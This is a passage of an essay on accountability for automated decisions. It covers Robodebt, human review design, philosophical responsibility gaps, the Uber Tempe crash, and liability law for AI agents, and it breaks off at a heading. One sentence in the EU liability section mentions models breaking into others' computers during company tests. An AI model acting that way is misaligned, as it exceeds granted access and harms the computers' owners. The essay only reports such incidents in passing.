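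In 2015 the government approved a plan to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier financial years. It expected the package containing the plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from these overpayments. To achieve this, it had to use far fewer staff per case. The system sent each person a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply or failed to explain it, the software took the income their employer had reported, often for the whole year, and divided it evenly between fortnights. It then charged them for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit they had received.

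Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Her pay averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights of the financial year, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The software would flag undeclared income in all 13 and issue a demand for repayment. Australian law based entitlement on what a person received in each fortnight, so that help would arrive when they had no money.

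The department had also made recipients do the checking. They had to find payslips up to five years old, although its website had told people to keep them for only six months. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and some letters in the full scheme went to old addresses. Others logged in and confirmed their annual income, which was correct, without being warned that the software would average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had processed, had debts based on averaging. The department often added a 10% penalty.

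The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judge, Jonathan Beach, noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to the debts.

Keeping the department's officers would have helped only if they had also kept their old method. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme in which staff raised debts from the same tax figures when people did not respond. An officer who must apply a wrong rule produces the same wrong debts, only more slowly. Officers needed the authority to reject averaging as proof, which the scheme did not give them.

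### Why complaints did not stop it

Many people complained early. By December 2016 newspapers were full of reports of false debts, and the main welfare organisation had written to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money and attacked the critics in the media.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The department first gave him only a newer legal opinion that supported the scheme. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials supplied it but falsely told him that the plan had since changed. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and from then on ministers cited his report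 against critics.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal did much better. In a number of cases they looked at the evidence, found that an average could not prove a debt, and set the debt aside. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had no easy way to learn of them. The tribunal members had the information, competence and authority to review one person's debt at a time, but none could halt the scheme.

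In August 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department did not have it finalised. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, and the government recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. That November, after its most senior legal adviser had rejected the practice, the government stopped using averaging as the sole proof of a debt. Shortly afterwards it settled a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

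Officials' dishonesty explains part of this failure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled officials preparing the plan for the cabinet. The commission cleared four other people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

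Some of the compensation has yet to be paid. A 2021 settlement provided about A$112 million, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Claimants who want an individual assessment should receive the first payments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

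The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies let independent experts examine the rules in their software, that a public body audit automated decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish important rulings. It also asked for better ways for frontline staff to report problems. Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making* explains that the law creating the new tribunal provided for a panel to hear cases that raise wider issues. Such a panel might have given the old tribunal's rulings on income averaging more weight, if someone had noticed the pattern and referred a case to it.

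### Fewer checks in better places

People who favour more autonomous machines can reasonably reply that much of this evidence shows people are poor at approving a long stream of mostly correct decisions, so designers should stop asking them to. Anthropic made this argument when it changed Claude Code's default so that users no longer approve each action.

The best evidence for the reply comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system rated the risk in each image and marked suspicious areas in those with the highest risk. A radiologist still read every image, but only the highest-risk images got a second reading. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using the system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and did 44%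 fewer readings. False alarms did not rise significantly.

The same idea would help in the earlier example. Suppose the software can pick out its 100 most doubtful decisions, and these contain 15 of the day's 20 errors. If the reviewer checks only these, she has nearly five minutes for each. If the extra time lets her catch 80% of the errors she sees, she corrects 12, and 8 wrong decisions remain instead of 14.

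These figures depend on the software flagging the decisions it is likely to get wrong. It may not do so, and nothing in Robodebt's formula would have marked a debt as doubtful because averaging had misstated the person's income. An agency therefore also needs someone to check a random sample of the decisions that looked certain against outside evidence. Checking a few hundred early debts against real payslips would probably have exposed the errors caused by averaging, but Human Services launched the online system without properly evaluating its pilots.

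Green's own remedy would apply before an agency starts using an algorithm for serious decisions. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned human checks work, and could not start until the explanation had been publicly reviewed and approved. This would establish authority over the whole system before launch, when Robodebt most lacked it. It would also take time and depend on agencies describing their systems honestly. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt after reviewing a proposal that did not mention averaging.

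### What to ask besides "is there a human?"

When an agency or company promises that a person always makes the final decision, the public can ask for details that are fairly easy to supply:

- How many cases does each reviewer handle in a day, and what does she see apart from the machine's recommendation?
- How often do reviewers overrule the machine, and what happens to those who do it a lot?
- How many errors do they catch when someone plants known errors among the cases? A low rate of overruling could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is looking, and this test helps to tell which.
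- Who checks the cases of people who never complain?
- Who reads all the appeals together, and can that person suspend the system?

The answers may show that the reviewer makes the results slightly worse. People might still want her there, because they think a claimant is owed a hearing from someone who can understand her situation, or because they want an official to answer for the refusal. Both are reasonable things to want, and in the example with 29 seconds per case, keeping the reviewer would lead to about four extra wrong decisions a day.

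## Can anyone be blamed for what an autonomous machine does?

An official who reviews a machine's decisions may not deserve the blame for its errors, even if she is there so that somebody can answer for them. If it is also unfair to blame the people who built and bought the software, then the machine can cause harm for which it seems unfair to blame anyone. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

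Blame is different from compensation, since an insurer can pay a victim without having done anything wrong. The next section deals with who pays. The moral question of blame comes first because people who disagree about who deserves blame will also disagree about what the law should do.

### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the idea that we can fairly blame someone only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With ordinary machines, we can use this rule to decide whom to blame. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

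When a machine learns, both its users and its programmers can have an excuse for the harm it does. Matthias imagined a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The parents only switched it on. The programmers wrote a learning method that worked as intended, and never told the robot to gallop. Neither the parents nor the programmers knew what it would do or controlled it at that moment. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible.

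The argument fits best where a machine goes on learning after its sale. Many current systems do most of their learning before release, so makers can at least test the version that people will use. A bigger weakness is that Matthias required people to know too much before they could be blamed. Suppose a company sells a million robot pets, and its trials suggest that one in 10,000 will injure a child each year. The company can expect about 100 injuries a year, even though it cannot say which children will be hurt. That estimate is enough to make it answerable for taking the risk, just as a drunk driver is answerable without knowing whom he will hit. Matthias dismissed such statistics in a footnote because they do not guarantee that a machine will work.

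Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, defended part of Matthias's claim. They argued that nobody can separate a neural network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, so its developers seem to be responsible for all of them or for none. They also argued that human actions raise the same difficulty, so the machines create no new responsibility gap. But they count an event as foreseeable only if most people would think it highly probable. By that standard, a drunk driver's crash is unforeseeable, because most drunk drivers get home without crashing.

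In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, or if it learned to make choices they could not predict. The commander sent it out but did not control its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot bear the blame themselves. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because this is the least respect owed to the enemy, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

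Sparrow did not think his argument applied to the weapons of 2007. He compared them to long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. His argument applies only to a machine that chooses for its own reasons, and it is hard to say when a weapon does that. Until one does, it is reasonable to apply the artillery rule and blame the commander for sending the weapon where it was likely to kill the wrong people.

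John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) draws on psychological research suggesting that, after a harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that they base punishment more on guilt than on deterring others. Insurance can compensate victims, but it cannot give them someone to blame. If robots cause more harm and neither they nor their makers deserve punishment, the desire to punish will go unsatisfied. Danaher feared that people would then punish scapegoats or lose respect for the law. He did not argue against robots, and he noted that people who oppose retribution might welcome the chance to change attitudes.

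### Is the gap new, or even real?

Organisations caused harms with no obvious culprit long before machines could learn. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", because when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He wanted to judge each official by what that person did and knew, rather than blame whoever is at the top or blame everyone equally.

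The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing several of them. Its software had errors, and the maker had left out hardware safety locks that protected patients on an earlier model. Nissenbaum also warned that people use the computer as a scapegoat and treat bugs as unavoidable. Neither the Therac-25 nor Robodebt's formula could learn, so machine learning cannot fully explain why it is hard to find someone to blame.

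Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because several people are each responsible for the same harm. This seems right in many cases, but in practice each of twenty contributors can blame the other nineteen, and an outsider may have no way to find out what any of them knew.

A common reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for choosing to use a machine they cannot predict. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci defends a strong version of this view, arguing that hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, answers that a decision to delegate, like other risky decisions, can be blameless even when the outcome is bad. For example, a city that switches to safer driverless vans does not wrong the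 victim of a crash merely by switching, but it is to blame if it ignored warnings or never checked whether cyclists would be worse off. On this view, nobody is to blame for some of the harms machines cause, as has always been true of some accidents, but a machine's unpredictability is not enough on its own to excuse the people who chose to use it.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. As Danaher summarises the argument, if people can trace a harm to a person, they can blame that person, and if they cannot, their demand for a culprit is misplaced. Tigard adds that humans often cannot give adequate reasons for their decisions either, yet others still demand answers from them. He thinks people can respond to a machine's failure by holding designers or users to account, or by changing how the machine behaves.

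Tigard is right that wanting someone to blame does not mean anyone is to blame. But whether people can trace a harm depends partly on earlier choices, such as whether the company kept records. An organisation that made its decisions untraceable would escape blame under the first part of his argument, though it would deserve blame for making them untraceable. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) agree with Tigard that people remain responsible despite large gaps in their knowledge and control, but object that he does not explain what justifies blaming them. They argue that blame helps people become more responsible. That would be a reason to blame engineers and managers, who can learn from it, even when their control was incomplete.

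Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four:

- A culpability gap is what Matthias described: nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own actions to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis that software suggested.
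- A public accountability gap leaves citizens without an explanation from the state, perhaps because a private supplier made the important choices.
- An active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong. Engineers or managers do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the means to do it.

These gaps need different remedies. Software that can explain its output might help the doctor, but it will not make a manager care about safety. Punishing an official does not help a benefit claimant understand how the state calculated her debt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to keep whole systems, including the people in them, responsive to human reasons, in line with the definition of meaningful human control discussed earlier. That goal is demanding, and it leaves open whom to blame when designers fall short. Their distinctions between the gaps are more useful than their remedy,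 because they show that a person can owe an explanation without deserving punishment.

### Gaps worth having

In a later article, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are desirable. His main example is a tragic choice, in which every option leaves a moral obligation unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them. People may blame her unfairly, and she may blame herself for years. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but this would fully spare people only if nobody then looked for another human to blame.

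Danaher limits the proposal to reliable systems and truly tragic choices, and accepts that too much delegation could weaken people's moral judgement. He also considers the worry that companies will use machines to disguise their own decisions. Critics have accused Facebook of doing this by blaming a complex algorithm after its system let advertisers target antisemites. Danaher responds that people should openly discuss whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it.

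With that condition, the argument is persuasive for a narrow set of cases. A hospital board could publish and defend the rule the machine follows, which would spare the doctor without hiding who chose the rule. But a ventilator shortage may result from a budget decision, and the people who made that decision should not be excused along with the doctor. Most of the harms in this debate are also not tragic in Danaher's sense. For example, Robodebt charged people for money they did not owe, and nobody had to choose between two terrible options in that case.

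### The person nearest the machine

While most of these philosophers worry that nobody will be blamed, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that the wrong person will be. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

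Elish's 2019 article draws on accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how often it occurs, but they do explain why people are tempted to blame the operator. The operator was present, had a formal duty to intervene and visibly failed, while the designers made their mistakes years earlier, in meetings that left less evidence.

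### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

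The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour when its sensors detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and changed the label several more times, ending with bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded its record of her movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross in front of the car. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did with her.

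The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second pause before any hard braking, because they feared that false alarms would trigger it needlessly. The software gave the safety driver no warning during the pause. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

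The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program on her work phone. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

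Uber's tests depended heavily on Vasquez. The company switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. It had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed Uber's test cars in 2016, and the state had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before it used public roads. The city also played a part, because a decorative brick path on the central reservation looked like a route across the road, although signs told people not to cross there. Herzberg crossed illegally, and drugs may have impaired her judgement.

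Vasquez was the only person charged with a crime. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that with a single employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. Uber had reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and Ducey banned the company from testing in Arizona.

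The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had some control, and it was reasonable to ask her to watch the road. It was less reasonable to expect her to do it alone for hours in a car that usually drove well. She deserved some blame, but she was the only one punished for a failure that many others helped cause.

The Tempe crash is also not an example of the gap Matthias described. People chose the one-second pause, the single driver and the disabled brakes, and each of those choices was easy to change. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The company also put a second employee back in its cars. Tempe was a problem of many hands, and investigators could describe most people's part in it because Uber gave them detailed records. With a newer system that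 learns to steer directly from examples, investigators might find no single rule, such as the pause, that somebody wrote and should have questioned, but they could still ask who decided how many people to put in the car.

### Whom do people blame?

Experiments suggest that the outcome in Tempe matches how people assign blame. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues described to participants fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore underreact to faults in automated cars.

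People can be blamed just for having the option to take over from a machine. Mads Arnestad and colleagues reported in 2024 that people held the human more responsible for a self-driving car's crash if the car had a manual mode, even when there was no time to use it. Participants also preferred cars with a manual mode, the feature that would expose them to more blame.

In a laboratory experiment by Till Feier and colleagues (2022), people who delegated a harmful decision escaped punishment more easily if they gave it to a machine rather than to another person. Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian (2024) found a self-serving bias in which people attributed responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's.

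Many people also want to punish the machine itself. In a study published in 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 people and found that many wanted to punish automated agents, although they did not think the agents had minds or that punishing them would achieve retribution or deterrence. This supports Danaher's claim that the desire to punish persists even when there is no suitable target. He also cites older experiments in which people blamed a robot more when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. He worried that manufacturers could exploit these tendencies by designing robots to attract the blame.

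In these studies, people mostly judged short, invented stories, without the grieving families and company lawyers of real cases. Participants' views may also change as AI agents become familiar. Still, the findings are a reason not to assign blame on first impressions, because an organisation could put a poorly equipped person beside its machine and expect the public to blame that person first.

### Naming someone in advance

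One way to prevent this is to require every organisation that releases an autonomous machine to name, beforehand, a person who will answer for it. Danaher discusses a military model in which commanders can be responsible for what their troops do. A named executive would have a personal reason to ask about error rates before the launch, which could close the active responsibility gap even if nothing went wrong. She would also have accepted the role knowingly, so blame would be less of a surprise.

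The military model has a bad precedent. In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he said he had not known about the crimes. A rule that strict would punish an executive who had done everything reasonable to prevent harm, and it might keep useful machines off the market. It would also be hard to apply to software that volunteers in many countries write together.

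A more moderate rule would require the named person to explain any serious harm, but would punish her only if she ignored a risk or failed to look for it. The public would have to decide whether that is enough after a death. Some people will think that a full explanation and a changed design matter most, while others will feel that somebody ought to suffer for it.

They would also have to decide whom to name. The user is a poor choice for an agent that works unattended, since she cannot steer it and may not know what it is doing. A caseworker or safety driver can answer for her own attention, but not for her workload or the design of the system. A software developer may know the machine's weaknesses without knowing where a customer will use it. The best choice is usually a senior person in the organisation that deploys the machine, provided she can see the test results and has the power to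 delay the launch or stop the machine. For a benefits system that might be the head of the agency, and for Uber's test cars it would have been an executive who could have put the second employee back in the car before Herzberg died.

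## Who answers in law when a machine causes harm?

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. When a machine causes harm, courts have to decide who is liable even if philosophers disagree about who deserves blame, because the victim bears the loss if the law makes nobody else pay. Lawmakers can place liability on people who did nothing wrong, for example because they profit from the machine or can insure against its mistakes more cheaply than anyone else.

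Suppose a man in England asks an AI agent to organise his wedding and gives it access to his bank account. The agent books a venue for the wrong year and pays a non-refundable £18,000. While comparing caterers, it also posts a review saying that a local caterer has a conviction for fraud. It has confused her with someone of the same name, and she loses £10,000 in bookings. One company sold the man the agent, and another developed the language model it runs on.

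### Contracts and carelessness

The man will probably try his bank first. Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (2026) that British law treats a payment as authorised if the customer consented in the agreed way, usually with a PIN or a fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled in the details. If he approved the £18,000 on his phone without reading the date, the bank ordinarily owes him nothing. If the payment went through without a security check that the rules required, the bank generally has to refund it. A credit card company will often suspend a disputed charge while it investigates, whereas money paid from a current account has already gone.

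He could also complain to the company that sold him the agent. Coyle expects many such disputes to count as poor performance of a service, for which consumer law offers remedies such as a repeat of the service or a lower price. If he pays £20 a month for the agent, a lower price would cover little of the £18,000. Business customers may do no better. The law firm Clifford Chance warns in its briefing *Agentic AI the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) that many technology contracts exclude liability for the types of harm a defective agent is most likely to cause.

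The caterer has no contract with anyone involved. She could sue for defamation, but only if she finds someone who counts as the publisher. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group whose statements on English law do not bind the courts, published its final view of liability for AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the taskforce would treat people as publishers if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. People are more likely to meet this test if they check the AI's output by hand first, or deliberately use the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of their business. The man did neither. The company that sold him the agent may have done the second, if it advertises that the agent posts reviews. The first factor may discourage companies from checking their agents' reviews before they appear,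 because doing so may increase their legal risk.

An American case shows how hard such a claim can be to win. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company. The journalist had not believed the answer, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Walters had also not shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss, whereas the caterer could point to her cancelled bookings.

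For most other accidental harm between people with no contract, the usual claim is negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the harm. The taskforce sees no conceptual reason why this cannot work for AI. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for later harm they could not foresee. This would probably protect the company behind the wedding agent's language model.

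Under negligence law, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, which economists describe as a comparison of costs. Suppose that one customer in 5,000 loses £18,000 each year because the agent does not confirm the date before a large payment. The expected loss is £3.60 per customer. If adding this check would cost the company £2 per customer, leaving it out is careless and the company should pay. If it would cost £5, leaving it out is reasonable, and the customers who lose £18,000 get nothing. At a company with a million customers, that would be 200 people a year.

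### Paying without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability the company would pay all 200 of them, whether or not it had been careless. The company would still leave out the £5 question, because compensation is cheaper, and would probably raise everyone's subscription by about £3.60 a year to cover the cost.

In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell also pointed out that once a company has taken reasonable care, negligence law gives it no financial reason to do less of a risky activity, whereas strict liability does, because the company must pay for every extra accident. A company that had to pay for every ruinous purchase its machine made might limit unattended spending to £200, or sell the most autonomous version only for tasks where mistakes cost little. Of the traditional rules, strict liability therefore has the most direct effect on how much autonomy companies give their machines.

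It also has drawbacks. Legal and insurance costs add to the £3.60, and some useful products may never reach the market. Customers who expect a refund may stop checking what they approve, though courts can reduce the damages of a careless victim. The taskforce gives the example of someone who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists.

Product liability is a narrower kind of strict liability. The manufacturer pays even if nobody proves it was careless, but only if the product was defective, meaning roughly that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. This rewards safe design and clear warnings, but people hurt by a product that was as safe as the law requires get no compensation.

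The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including AI systems, that reaches the market from 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company counts as the manufacturer if it develops an agent or sells one under its own brand, and its terms cannot take away the victim's rights. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that the company can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update while it controls the software. Because companies hold most of the evidence, courts can order them to disclose it. If a company refuses, the court will presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Courts can make a similar presumption when a product is so complex that the victim would struggle to prove the defect.

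Even so, the directive would do little for the couple if they were marrying in Vienna. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not financial loss alone. If a defect had caused the agent to delete the man's family photographs, he could claim compensation from its seller, but he could not claim for the venue. The caterer would have a claim only if the review had damaged her health. ActuIA reports that the American bank JPMorgan Chase similarly warned its customers on 13 October that anyone who gives an agent their login details will bear the losses.

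Victims also depend on national laws that put the directive into effect, because they cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Under the directive, a one-person business that sells an app will face the same rule as a kettle manufacturer. Januschewsky, who builds software alone, argues that the directive matters more to small developers than the AI Act does.

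In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and presume, in some cases, that a company's carelessness had caused what the system did. It would not have created a new right to sue, but it could have helped people whose losses the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

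Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October in which Socialists and Greens asked for such a law again. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. Her answer is incomplete, because the Act mostly governs how companies build and run their systems, and a fine for breaking it does not go to the victim. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted the new law to cover testing and development too. This would fill a gap, since a model that breaks into somebody's computers during a company's own tests may not yet be on the market. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents of this kind have intensified the European debate.

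### Tesla's third of the blame

The best-known American verdict on a partly automated car divided responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while pressing the accelerator. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

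In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had released it before it was safe. Tesla blamed only the driver, McGee. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had already settled. His share of the roughly $129 million in total compensation was about $86 million, more than almost any driver could pay. Dividing responsibility can therefore leave victims with much less than the jury thinks they lost.

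Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed in July supporting Tesla. The states argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation, and ask the court to overturn the judgment or cut the punitive award to three times "the net compensatory damages". If that phrase means Tesla's own share of those damages, the punitive award would be limited to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to add safety features that are not standard in the industry.

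A very large award can discourage a company from selling a product that saves lives overall, as the states argue. But the trial also brought out crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. An independent researcher recovered the data, and in October 2025 the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. In Tempe, by contrast, the safety driver was the only person punished and Uber settled privately, so no jury decided how responsible the company was for the death.

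### Treating the machine like an employee

If a firm's human wedding planner had written the false review at work, the caterer could probably have sued the firm, even if it had chosen and trained him carefully. This rule, called vicarious liability, gives employers a reason to supervise their staff and lets victims sue a defendant who can pay.

The taskforce concluded that English law does not extend vicarious liability to software, because an employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong by another legal person, and an AI system is not one. There are exceptions for duties that the law does not let anyone delegate. The caterer has no such duty, but a hospital has a duty to treat its patients safely. The hospital would probably be liable if AI harmed a patient in breach of that duty, even if its decision to use the AI was reasonable.

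Parliament could close the gap by making businesses liable for their agents as they are for their staff. Extending the rule to private users would be harsher, since the bridegroom would owe the caterer £10,000 for a sentence he never saw. He also could not recover his own £18,000 loss, because he would be the person liable for it.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a new rule. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to another page, where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference. At British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, the airline suggested that the chatbot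 was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. It was also an easier case than the caterer's, because Moffatt was a customer who had relied on what the airline's chatbot told him.

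### Could the machine itself be liable?

Air Canada's argument would have made its chatbot the defendant, but the chatbot had no money to pay damages. Legal personhood would let a machine own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, as companies do. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and by 2020 Parliament had decided that AI did not need legal personality.

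The case for making machines legal persons does not depend on whether they have minds, because companies are legal persons and do not have minds either. If every wedding agent had to hold £50,000 before it could operate, a caterer with a claim would know whom to sue and where the money was. But a law could require the seller to hold the £50,000 or buy insurance without making the agent a person. Personhood would add a new way to escape liability and reward owners for keeping their money elsewhere, since a seller could set up an agent with £500 and leave its victims to divide that sum.

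Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying. No American court has granted AI personhood, and a ban does not by itself determine which human must pay for harm an AI system causes.

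California took a more practical approach with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow and says that some developers had tried the argument. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or point to other people's share of the fault. If the wedding were in California, the company could not tell the caterer that its agent had acted alone, but it could tell her that nobody could have expected the mistake. When a machine is unpredictable, these two defences may sound much alike, and courts will have to decide how far they differ.

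### Moving responsibility out of the driving seat

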